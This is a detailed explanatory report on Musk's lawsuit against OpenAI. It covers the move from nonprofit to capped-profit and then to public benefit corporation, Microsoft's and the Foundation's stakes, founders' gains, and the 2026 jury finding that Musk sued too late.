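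Altman gave Musk notice of the new company. Besides the draft terms and draft announcement of 2018 and 2019, he emailed Musk in December 2018 that he was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. He also offered to discuss fundraising, but preferred not to do so by email. In March 2019 he told Musk that investors in the capped-profit company understood "they should never expect a profit". OpenAI had set the cap so high that investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the rest. Altman's phrase was a reasonable warning to investors about risk, but it gave Musk a poor idea of how much they could gain if OpenAI succeeded.

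Musk complained to Altman in October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion. Altman replied by text, "I agree this feels bad". He reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him shares, and said he had seen no alternative to changing the structure because OpenAI needed so much capital. He neither admitted breaking a promise nor denied that there had been an understanding.

### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

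OpenAI was fairly open in its first three years. In 2016 it released Gym, a free set of test environments for software that learns, which many researchers adopted. In June 2018 it published the code and weights of its first GPT language model with the paper. But Brockman had told Musk that January that "we don't encourage paper writing". In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

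OpenAI first withheld a major language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Sutskever had described this kind of caution to Musk in 2016. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and the complete weights in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It never released the training data.

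In July 2019, between the first and last stages of that release, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, and OpenAI gave it an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year. The model could not be open source during that year, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. For another nine months, OpenAI's certificate still committed it to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". That phrase may have been broad enough to allow an exception for a model that OpenAI had contracted to keep closed, but the restriction was commercial and had nothing to do with safety.

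OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release the model's weights. Outsiders could use the model only by paying for access to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for research, that few people could afford to run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI also withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that month that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake.

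OpenAI continued to publish some of its work. In 2022, for example, it released Whisper, a speech-recognition model that anyone may download. But it published no new open-weight language model for more than five years after GPT-2. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on this question. That August it released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It did not publish their training data, and it kept its most capable models closed.

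On this evidence, Musk is right that OpenAI went from publishing most of its important work to withholding most of it, partly because of competition. The University of Western Australia's commentary says that openness was part of the original deal and that others could freely use OpenAI's models, code and research. That goes further than the certificate and is closer to what OpenAI told the tax authorities in 2016, though OpenAI referred then to software in general and did not promise to release every model.

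### Promise or restriction

The documents show that open source was a public aim, which OpenAI qualified from the beginning and removed from its certificate in 2020. In the published emails, nobody promises Musk that OpenAI will publish its best models, and he had agreed in writing that it did not always have to.

Musk has a better case on the nonprofit structure. After he made that structure a condition of further funding, Altman and Brockman repeatedly reassured him about it between September 2017 and January 2018. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but too weak to justify an emergency order, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. At a hearing in January 2026, she said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the structure, New India Abroad reported.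 Altman and OpenAI said at the trial that there was never such a promise, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Taken literally, the assurances amount to a promise to try. "Try our best" and "would like to continue" allow for failure, and OpenAI can point to the months it spent looking for donations. The wording is a weaker defence for someone who privately hoped to switch, which is why Brockman's notes matter so much. Musk had a fair grievance about candour, but nothing the founders wrote to him committed them to remaining a nonprofit in all circumstances.

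There is even less evidence that Musk's gifts carried an enforceable restriction. In its motion, OpenAI argued that Musk, like most donors, gave money for its general purposes, and that such a gift creates no separate trust for the donor to enforce. OpenAI's tax returns and audited accounts listed no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them but did not object. In October 2025, he dropped his claim that OpenAI had broken an implied contract.

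The bylaws also support OpenAI. They gave OpenAI "complete control and discretion" over every contribution unless the board decided otherwise in a particular case. The directors approved this rule in January 2016. Musk was probably one of them, since by his own account he belonged to OpenAI from its founding until he left the board. If he wanted special terms, he could have asked the board for a resolution, but his lawyers have not identified one.

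Even Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, sometimes described the terms in general language. In March 2025 he said Altman had accepted Musk's donations knowing that they had to be used "for the public's benefit" (Fortune, 2025), a condition that applies to donations to every charity.

Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless refused to reject the claim before trial. She reasoned that a gift can have a specific purpose even when it matches what the charity already does. If a donor gives a hospital money for medical research, the hospital holds it in trust for research, even though research is already part of its work. Musk could likewise have given money to a nonprofit, open-source organisation on condition that it stay that way. Whether he did was a question for the trial. This reasoning helps donors a good deal, but Musk still needed evidence that he, like the hospital's donor, had named a purpose for his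 gifts. He had mainly OpenAI's public statements and a quarrelsome email that he sent after giving most of his money.

The strictest limit on OpenAI's property came from its certificate of incorporation, which dedicated everything it owned to charitable purposes and barred private persons from benefiting. This limit applied regardless of what Musk or any other donor had been told. OpenAI itself cited a 1953 California Supreme Court decision that a charity's declared purposes place all its assets in a charitable trust. That trust would forbid OpenAI's leaders to transfer the charity's property to themselves or to investors for less than it was worth, but it would not require OpenAI to publish its models or prevent it from setting up a company.

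## Where the nonprofit's assets went and who gained

Whether OpenAI's leaders stayed within that limit depends on what the nonprofit owned, what it gave up and what it got back. In 2019 the nonprofit transferred its research operation to the capped-profit company, but kept control and a claim on any very large profits. In 2025 it exchanged that claim for shares.

### What the nonprofit handed over in 2019

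Until 2019 the nonprofit did OpenAI's research itself. It employed the researchers, owned the software they wrote, and paid for computers largely out of donations. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which already employed about 100 people and would continue the nonprofit's research. The nonprofit kept the right to govern the company, some educational programmes and its policy work. Judge Gonzalez Rogers recorded that nearly all the intellectual property and every employee went to the for-profit side.

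OpenAI gave no price for the transfer in its announcement. In return for its assets, the nonprofit received control of the company and a claim on its future profits, which worked like this:

1. Each investor or employee with a stake agreed in advance to a cap on what they could receive. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times the sum they put in.
2. The company could pay them a share of its profits until they reached their caps.
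3. Everything above the caps went to the nonprofit.

TechCrunch reported at the time that an investor who put in $10 million would have to receive $1 billion before the cap had any effect. Some people doubted that such a high cap would make OpenAI any different from other AI start-ups. OpenAI said the 100-fold cap matched the risk, and that it expected later investors to accept lower ones.

OpenAI also expected the caps to matter. It wrote that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff. Even one order of magnitude, a factor of ten, would have left the nonprofit with about 90% of the value.

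The nonprofit's claim on OpenAI's profits weakened before 2025. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap on its first investors' returns would rise over time. A higher cap can only move money from the nonprofit to investors, unless the investors give something in return.

Safeguards against self-dealing allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the company, and barred those who did from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In March 2019, three of the eight directors worked for the company: Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who chaired the board.

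A charity that moves its research into a company it controls keeps the research, but it loses value when other people get a share of the future profits for less than that share is worth. Investors paid cash for their shares, while employees received theirs in return for work, which is much harder to value.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that the remaining nonprofit had one employee, $4,433 in donations that year and $14.0 million in net assets. The nonprofit reported holding an interest in OpenAI's operating companies but listed no investment value for it. The balance sheet therefore left out almost all of the nonprofit's value, so nobody could have used it to judge a fair exchange.

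### What Microsoft received

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 onward. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that it did so through a series of agreements to license OpenAI's intellectual property (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Microsoft therefore got both a financial interest in OpenAI and the right to use its technology.

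Emails presented at the trial show why the licences mattered so much to Nadella, who wrote, "I don't want us to end up as IBM and OpenAI as Microsoft," Oninvest reported. In the 1980s IBM hired Microsoft, then a small company, to supply an operating system but let it keep the rights to the software, and Microsoft later outgrew IBM.

In the 2025 recapitalisation, Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI. *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) valued the stake at $135 billion, more than ten times what Microsoft had invested. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel has verified.

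Microsoft gained access to AGI as well as its $135 billion stake. Its 2020 licence had excluded AGI, the technology the nonprofit existed to steer, but by 2025 Microsoft had a contractual right to use it for several years. Nadella argues that Microsoft took the risk "when no one else was willing", and the small sums OpenAI had raised from donors support that claim.

### What the nonprofit exchanged in 2025

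The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps. It received ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value with everyone else's, and investors and employees no longer had caps. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division at the closing on 28 October 2025. The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company:

| Holder | Share | Value if the company is worth $500 billion |
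|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

A warrant is a right to obtain shares later on terms fixed in advance. The Foundation's warrant lasts 15 years and gives the Foundation shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold by the end of that period. The further the price is above that level, the more shares it gets. OpenAI has described the amount only as "significant".

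The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously after consulting independent financial advisers. Altman was a director, but the others were not OpenAI employees. The final stake was also larger than the $100 billion minimum that OpenAI's chair had announced in September (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*).

The exchange also brought in money. A few days earlier, the Japanese investment group SoftBank had reportedly approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI on condition that it complete the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE. This supports OpenAI's case that the nonprofit gave up its claim for a business reason, but the nonprofit still had to get a fair price for that claim.

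### How much the Foundation's stake is worth

The Foundation's stake has grown since the closing, though published figures differ. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares (presumably the warrant), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion. Quartz (2026) put the Foundation's stake at about $200 billion, or 23.5% of the company. The difference is probably due to dilution, which reduces existing shareholders' percentages when a company sells new shares.

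Other accounts from the trial conflict with this. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* still puts the Foundation's stake at 27% and quotes Brockman valuing it at $150 billion. Those numbers imply a valuation of about $556 billion for the company, so Brockman was probably using an older one. Quartz's figure fits the $852 billion valuation better.

With Quartz's figure, the stake compares as follows with the roughly $135 million that the nonprofit raised in donations and with the $97.4 billion that Musk and his partners offered for its assets in February 2025:

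| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of OpenAI | $500 billion | $852 billion |
| Foundation's shares | $130 billion | About $200 billion |
| Multiple of all donations | About 960 | About 1,480 |
| Multiple of Musk's offer | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Musk's offer looks low in this table because OpenAI was worth much less when he made it. Its last completed funding round, in October 2024, had valued it at $157 billion, and by the spring of 2025 it was valued at $300 billion. His price was 62% of the lower valuation and 32% of the higher one, both more than the 26% that the Foundation accepted in October 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because Musk would have bought control along with the assets, whereas the Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI also maintains that the offer was a sham. If the offer was serious, it gives some reason to think that the nonprofit's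 share should have been larger.

A public market may soon give a more reliable price for the Foundation's shares. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI said it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Bloomberg had reported during the trial that OpenAI's valuation was approaching $1 trillion. But the later value of the Foundation's shares can't show whether the 2025 exchange was fair, because the claim it gave up would have changed in value too.

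### Whether the exchange was fair

The best comparison for the new stake is the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps. If the business earns its owners a total of V over its lifetime and the caps add up to C, then under the 2019 terms, in simplified form, the nonprofit would receive V − C, or nothing if V is less than C. Under the 2025 terms it receives 0.26 × V, not counting the warrant or dilution. The two amounts are equal when V is about 1.35 times C.

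OpenAI has not published C. The early caps allowed investors to receive more than $250 billion, and later investors presumably added to that. In the table below, the two columns for the old claim use $250 billion and an invented total of $1 trillion.

| Total earned for owners (V) | Old claim, caps of $250 billion | Old claim, caps of $1 trillion | New stake of 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
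| $500 billion | $250 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The nonprofit gains from the exchange if the business does moderately well, because it might otherwise have got nothing, but it gives up most of a very large sum if the business does extremely well.

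The $500 billion valuation is consistent with either a gain or a loss for the nonprofit, depending on how likely OpenAI is to earn far more than the caps. Suppose the caps total $1 trillion. If OpenAI were certain to earn its owners exactly $500 billion, the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the caps would be worthless, and it would gain $130 billion from the new stake. If OpenAI instead had a one-in-twenty chance of earning $10 trillion and otherwise earned nothing, the average would still be $500 billion and the new stake would still be worth $130 billion on average. But the old claim would be worth a twentieth of $9 trillion, or $450 billion. The warrant, which pays out only after a very large rise in the share price, would make up part of the difference.

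AI companies are closer to the second case than most businesses are. OpenAI also described that case in 2019, when it predicted returns far above the caps. The exchange therefore looks worst if that prediction was right.

OpenAI's best reply is that the old terms would have limited its growth. If investors had refused to put in more money under the caps, and OpenAI had therefore earned only $300 billion, even the lower caps of $250 billion would have left the nonprofit with $50 billion. The nonprofit does better with 26% of a larger company. SoftBank's condition is evidence that investors wanted the change, but not that they would have refused to invest if the Foundation had asked for 35%.

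OpenAI's advisers and the investment bank that Delaware hired could probably see the caps and make this calculation properly, but outsiders can't. The total of the caps, together with the advisers' estimate of the chances of very large profits, would be the best evidence for settling this part of the dispute.

### What Brockman gained

Brockman testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). The stake is about 3.5% of the company. He acquired it when the for-profit company received the nonprofit's assets in 2019, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. The nonprofit's tax return lists his 2024 pay as $240,176, all of it from related organisations.

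Musk's lawyer Steven Molo reminded Brockman that he had asked himself in a note what would take him to $1 billion, and asked why he had not given most of the rest of his stake to the Foundation. Bloomberg's headline put the suggested gift at $29 billion (*Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Molo also repeatedly contrasted the stake with $100,000 that Brockman had not donated. Brockman answered that the Foundation's wealth was "something we've built through hard blood, sweat, and tears" since Musk left.

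That answer has some merit. Founders of successful start-ups often own more than 3.5%, and in 2019 the stake was in a research laboratory with no products. Brockman then helped run the laboratory for seven years.

Unlike most founders, Brockman began with a charity's research. His stake was valuable partly because of software and a reputation that donors had paid for while he chaired the charity's board. American law lets a charity pay its officers reasonably for their work, but not give them a share of its property as a favour. The test is whether the award was reasonable when OpenAI made it, so its value in 2026 proves little by itself. OpenAI's 2019 announcement did not include the size of the founders' shares or the names of the directors who approved them. Brockman became extremely rich from the restructuring, but without those facts one cannot say that he was overpaid.

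Musk had written a week earlier that Brockman got tens of billions in stock. Brockman's testimony confirmed the amount, at least on paper, but not that he stole the shares.

OpenAI's employees also gained. Together they held about 25% of the company at the time of the trial, worth some $213 billion at the May valuation. If that 25% includes Brockman's stake, he held about a seventh of it.

### What Altman gained

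Altman, by contrast, says he has no ownership stake in OpenAI, as Quartz reported during the trial. OpenAI used to state on its website that he had a small indirect interest through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. He gave the nonprofit $3.75 million, about a tenth of what Musk gave, and passed equity interests to employees, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). His reported pay for 2024 was $65,638, with other compensation estimated at $48,036.

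Even if Altman owns no part of OpenAI, he can profit from its contracts with companies he has invested in, because those contracts can raise the value of his shares. He owns shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which has a contract with OpenAI. He was a large shareholder in the discussion site Reddit when it agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with data.

Musk made a stronger claim about these interests in April, when he wrote that Altman had taken a cut of "dozens" of OpenAI's side deals, in the style of Y Combinator. Y Combinator takes a small share of each start-up it supports, so the comparison suggests that Altman demanded shares in return for OpenAI's business. The Reddit case does not fit that description, because Altman invested in Reddit in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, and the two companies said when they announced their agreement that OpenAI's independent directors had approved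 it. Cerebras and Reddit are also only two companies. Musk was right that Altman has conflicts of interest, but he gave no evidence in the post for "dozens" of deals or for an exchange of contracts for shares.

Brockman disclosed in court that he had closer financial ties to Altman than the public knew. Musk's lawyers argued that these ties gave Brockman a reason to support Altman and compromised his independence, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

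Musk's prediction that Altman would receive stock after the lawsuit had some basis, because OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said in 2024 that the board had discussed paying Altman in equity. But the prediction does not show that Altman had already profited, and as of the trial he still said he owned no stock in OpenAI. If OpenAI goes public, it will have to disclose its executives' shareholdings and its significant dealings with companies in which they have a material interest. Its prospectus could therefore provide far better evidence on both of Musk's claims about Altman than is available now.

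### Taking the charity's assets

Stealing ordinarily means taking property without the owner's consent. Nothing in the published record shows Altman or Brockman doing that. The nonprofit's board approved the transactions, OpenAI announced both restructurings, and the nonprofit got something in return each time.

A charity's leaders can also misuse its property with the board's approval, by selling it to themselves or their associates for less than it is worth. Bloomberg Government reported that Molo made this kind of argument to the jury, saying Microsoft's $13 billion had allowed Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves. There is little evidence that Altman did. Brockman certainly gained, but whether he did so at the charity's expense depends on what the assets transferred in 2019 were worth, and OpenAI published no price for them.

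The strongest complaint about 2025 is that the nonprofit sold its claim on enormous profits for too little. The complaint is serious, and the published figures neither prove nor refute it. It concerns Altman and Brockman less than it does Microsoft, the other investors and the employees, whose returns were no longer capped.

### Taking control of the charity

There is better evidence that the nonprofit lost control over its business. In 2019 it fully controlled the company. It now appoints the directors and has a say over safety and a few major decisions, under conditions the attorneys general negotiated. OpenAI has objected to the claim that it planned to "convert" the nonprofit into a for-profit. It is right that the nonprofit was always going to survive, but the nonprofit now has less power than it did.

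The 2019 transfer made it harder for the nonprofit to use its power over the company. Once the researchers worked for the company and owned stakes in it, they had a financial reason to oppose any board decision that threatened its growth. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The nonprofit had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not do so and keep the staff who made the business valuable.

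"Stole" still overstates what Altman and Brockman did. Brockman was no longer on the nonprofit's board when it agreed to the recapitalisation, and Altman had only one vote. Neither man received the special shares that carry the power to appoint the company's directors. Most of the control the nonprofit lost went to a company board with nearly the same members as its own. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the Foundation's governance has alarmed leaders of other nonprofits more than anything else about it.

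Musk's alternative was not obviously better for the charity either. Altman testified that in 2017 the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of the proposed company if he died, and that Musk suggested he might pass it to his children. Altman was recalling a conversation with an opponent, but his account is consistent with the control Musk asked for in writing.

### Changing the charity's purpose

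The stated purpose has not changed. The mission of both the Foundation and the company is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the nonprofit used the same words in its 2024 tax return.

OpenAI's work and priorities have changed since 2019. That year it wrote that it could create the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". EconoTimes reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion by November 2026. Every investor and employee in the company it formed in 2019 signed an agreement that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Since 2025 the company's directors have had to put the mission ahead of profit only in decisions about safety and security.

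OpenAI can fairly answer that products pay for the research, and that it warned in 2019 it might update its structure "as the world changes". Selling products is a method, which a charity may change. The mission's weaker priority is harder to explain this way, because it affects what the company does when the mission and profit conflict.

The nonprofit's work has shifted towards giving money away. Taylor (2025) announced its $25 billion commitment in *Built to benefit everyone* in October 2025, and the nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

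No rule requires the OpenAI Foundation to spend faster. It still qualifies as a public charity, a category with no minimum annual payout, according to Aprill in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. A private foundation, the usual legal form for a rich grant-making charity, must generally distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The grants the OpenAI Foundation had approved by December 2026 amounted to about 0.6% of its assets.

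## What the 2026 trial decided

In August 2024 Musk asked the federal court in Oakland, California, to rule that OpenAI's leaders had misused the charity's assets. The trial began on 27 April 2026 and ended on 18 May, when the jury found that he had sued too late and Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had wronged the charity, so no court had found the accusation true or false when Musk repeated it in August.

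### The claims that reached the jury

Only two of the 26 claims in Musk's November 2024 complaint went to trial, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge had thrown out some of the others, including two civil racketeering claims that she dismissed "with prejudice", meaning Musk could not bring them again, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). Musk dropped several himself, including the last of his fraud claims three days before jury selection.

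Other claims are still pending. Law360 reported that in March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers offered a fast trial on the charitable trust claim and any closely related ones because of the public interest at stake. She left the rest for later, including a claim that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law in the way they raised money. SFist (2026) described that claim as still unresolved after the verdict.

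Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* counts three claims at the trial instead of two, because it includes the one against Microsoft:

| Claim | Defendants | What Musk had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | His gifts created a trust for a particular purpose, and the defendants used the property for something else |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | The defendants gained from the breach and could not fairly keep what they gained |
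| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | There was a breach, and Microsoft knew of it and gave substantial help |

None of these claims required Musk to prove that anyone had lied to get his money, as fraud would have. That made his task easier, but even a complete victory would not have been a finding of theft in the everyday sense, because a charity's leaders can breach a trust while honestly believing that they are serving its mission.

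Musk's hardest task was to show that a trust existed. His lawyers relied partly on 2015 text messages in which Altman asked him to donate $30 million over five years. Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and added that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

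This exchange is better evidence for Musk than the angry email he sent in 2017, because it came before he gave any money. It shows that the form of the organisation mattered to him and that Altman knew it. But Musk was asking for a discussion, and did not say which direction would be wrong. That November he suggested a company with a parallel nonprofit, which also shows that he did not think a pure nonprofit was the only acceptable form.

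His lawyers also argued that he could sue even if he hadn't set a condition himself. In a brief filed on 30 April, they relied on a California law that protects people whom a charity asks for donations. They said OpenAI had "solicited" Musk's gifts, accepted them and then misused them. OpenAI answered that there was "no legal or factual basis" for saying this created a trust, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). If Musk was right about the law, Altman's request for $30 million would matter more than anything Musk wrote in reply. The verdict didn't settle whether he was right.

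OpenAI also raised the defence of "unclean hands", which bars a person who has behaved badly in a matter from asking a court for fairness in the same matter. OpenAI said that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a competing AI business. The jurors did not reach that question either.

### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted the court to take away the defendants' gains rather than repay his losses. He therefore demanded $134 billion, about 3,500 times the $38 million he had donated. Daniel Schrager reported in the Daily Journal that C. Paul Wazzan, an expert witness for Musk, traced that sum in OpenAI's value to the donations.

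Press reports give several other totals. The $130 billion in Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* is probably Wazzan's figure rounded down. Fortune gave $150 billion, and Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* gave more than $180 billion. The higher totals may reflect a later valuation of OpenAI or added penalties, though this is a guess. Wazzan's figure is the safest because he presented it in court for Musk's side.

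Reports also disagree about who would have received the money. By the time of the trial, Musk had promised to take nothing for himself. Tom's Hardware says the money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, and Fortune says it would have gone to a charitable trust, though they may mean the same recipient. *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk, Says His OpenAI Lawsuit Was Too Late* (2026) refers to money the defendants "would have owed Musk", which fits his earlier request but not his final one.

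The nonprofit would have gained less than the full sum because it owns about a quarter of the company that would have had to pay much of it. Every $10 billion the company paid would have lowered the value of the nonprofit's shares by roughly $2.5 billion. Money from Microsoft would not have had this effect.

Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the change to a for-profit company. In its filing of 10 April, OpenAI reminded the judge that in 2024 Musk had asked her to block the recapitalisation unless the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave "proper approvals". Both later let a revised version proceed, though they did not formally endorse it. Their decision would have made it harder to persuade a judge to unwind the deal.

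Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into two phases. The jury heard the first, on liability, and she would decide remedies alone in the second.

### Three weeks in Oakland

Jury selection took five hours. The judge and the lawyers questioned 40 people from the San Francisco Bay Area and seated nine, six women and three men. Altman and Brockman attended, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) called unusual for well-known technology executives. The jurors then heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses.

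After the opening statements by Molo and Savitt on 28 April, Musk testified first, over three days.

Savitt cross-examined Musk mainly about the gap between the $1 billion he had once pledged and the $38 million he gave, his own interest in a for-profit OpenAI, his company xAI, and what he had known by 2019. The first three could hurt Musk's credibility or weaken his claim that he had attached conditions to his gifts, but only the last could end the case by itself.

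Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, testified next, and lawyers asked him about restrictions on the donations. Later witnesses included Shivon Zilis, Brockman, Altman, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

Musk's side called David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, who testified that people at nonprofits customarily accept lower pay than they could earn elsewhere because they care about the mission. Brockman's stake clearly contrasted with that custom, but OpenAI maintained that it could not have hired leading researchers for lower pay.

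Musk's lawyers also presented evidence about Altman's investments. According to Law360, they said he owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that had since made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI, including Cerebras and the fusion power developer Helion Energy. This adds Helion to the known conflicts of interest and shows how large they are, but not that Altman received the stakes in return for OpenAI's business.

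Gonzalez Rogers kept AI safety almost entirely out of the trial. She said a federal court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". She repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions on it. She also barred Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and expert witness for Musk, from using the word "extinction" because she thought it would prejudice the jury.

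The judge's decision kept the jury to the legal question, but it also limited what any verdict could have meant. Whether OpenAI still serves its charitable purpose depends largely on how safely it builds AI, and the jurors heard far less about safety than about shares, emails and donations.

In his closing argument on 14 May, Molo told the jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, while nothing corroborated Musk. But OpenAI could win on its timing defence even if the jurors did not believe Altman, because that defence depended mainly on what Musk had received and written.

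Microsoft faced only the aiding and abetting claim, and its lawyer, Russell Cohen, told the jury that the quarrel between Musk and Altman was essentially none of Microsoft's business. Nadella had testified on 11 May that Musk never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment, which helped on the question of what Microsoft knew. But Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered in 2018 whether OpenAI's donors knew about the commercial plans, so Musk's side had some evidence that people at Microsoft saw the problem.

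### Why the jury found that Musk sued too late

Statutes of limitations exist because old claims are hard to judge fairly once witnesses have forgotten details and documents have disappeared. Local News Matters (2026) reported before the trial that the limits for Musk's claims were two, three or four years, depending on the claim.

The first of the verdict form's eight questions were about timing. For his claims to be on time, Musk had to have learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, or after November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026). These dates are consistent with a three-year limit, since Musk filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant in the amended complaint of 14 November.

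The clock does not always start when the wrong happens. Under California's discovery rule, it can start later, when the injured person learns of the wrong or has enough reason for suspicion that a sensible person would investigate. The dispute was therefore about what Musk knew, and what he should have looked into, before the cut-off:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for the for-profit arm |
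| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company, and Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| September 2020 | Musk writes that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI |
| **August 2021** | **Cut-off for the claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman** |
| October 2022 | Musk complains to Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation |
| Late 2022 | Musk learns of Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment |
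| August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Musk said he discovered the breach at the time of the $10 billion deal in late 2022. His lawyers stressed that the deal gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's intellectual property and a bigger long-term stake.

The gaps in what Altman had told Musk about the for-profit arm gave this account some support. Schrager reported that Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case over timing before the trial, because she considered timing a factual dispute for the jury. Swift (2026), in *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call*, expected the jurors to find the question difficult.

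Musk's 2020 post, written about eleven months before the cut-off, was still a serious problem for him. He had said publicly that a company had captured the charity he funded, so he had reason to ask what the company had received, and he could afford lawyers to find out.

The strongest parts of Musk's case about the charity also weakened it on timing. The transfer of staff and technology, the high profit cap and Brockman's stake all dated from 2019, so when Molo stressed them, he also reminded the jurors that the wrong was five years old when Musk sued. The recapitalisation of October 2025 was recent, but the attorneys general had reviewed it.

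The defendants also argued that the claims rested on donations OpenAI had used up years before the cut-off. This argument is strong only if the trust covered just Musk's money, which nobody could have misused in 2022 or 2023 because it was already gone. Musk's side took the trust to cover what the money had helped to build, including the technology, which OpenAI still had.

### The verdict

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May and finished at 10:23, according to Tom's Hardware. In the remedies phase, Wazzan had been testifying about the $134 billion for an hour when the clerk interrupted to tell the judge that the jurors had finished.

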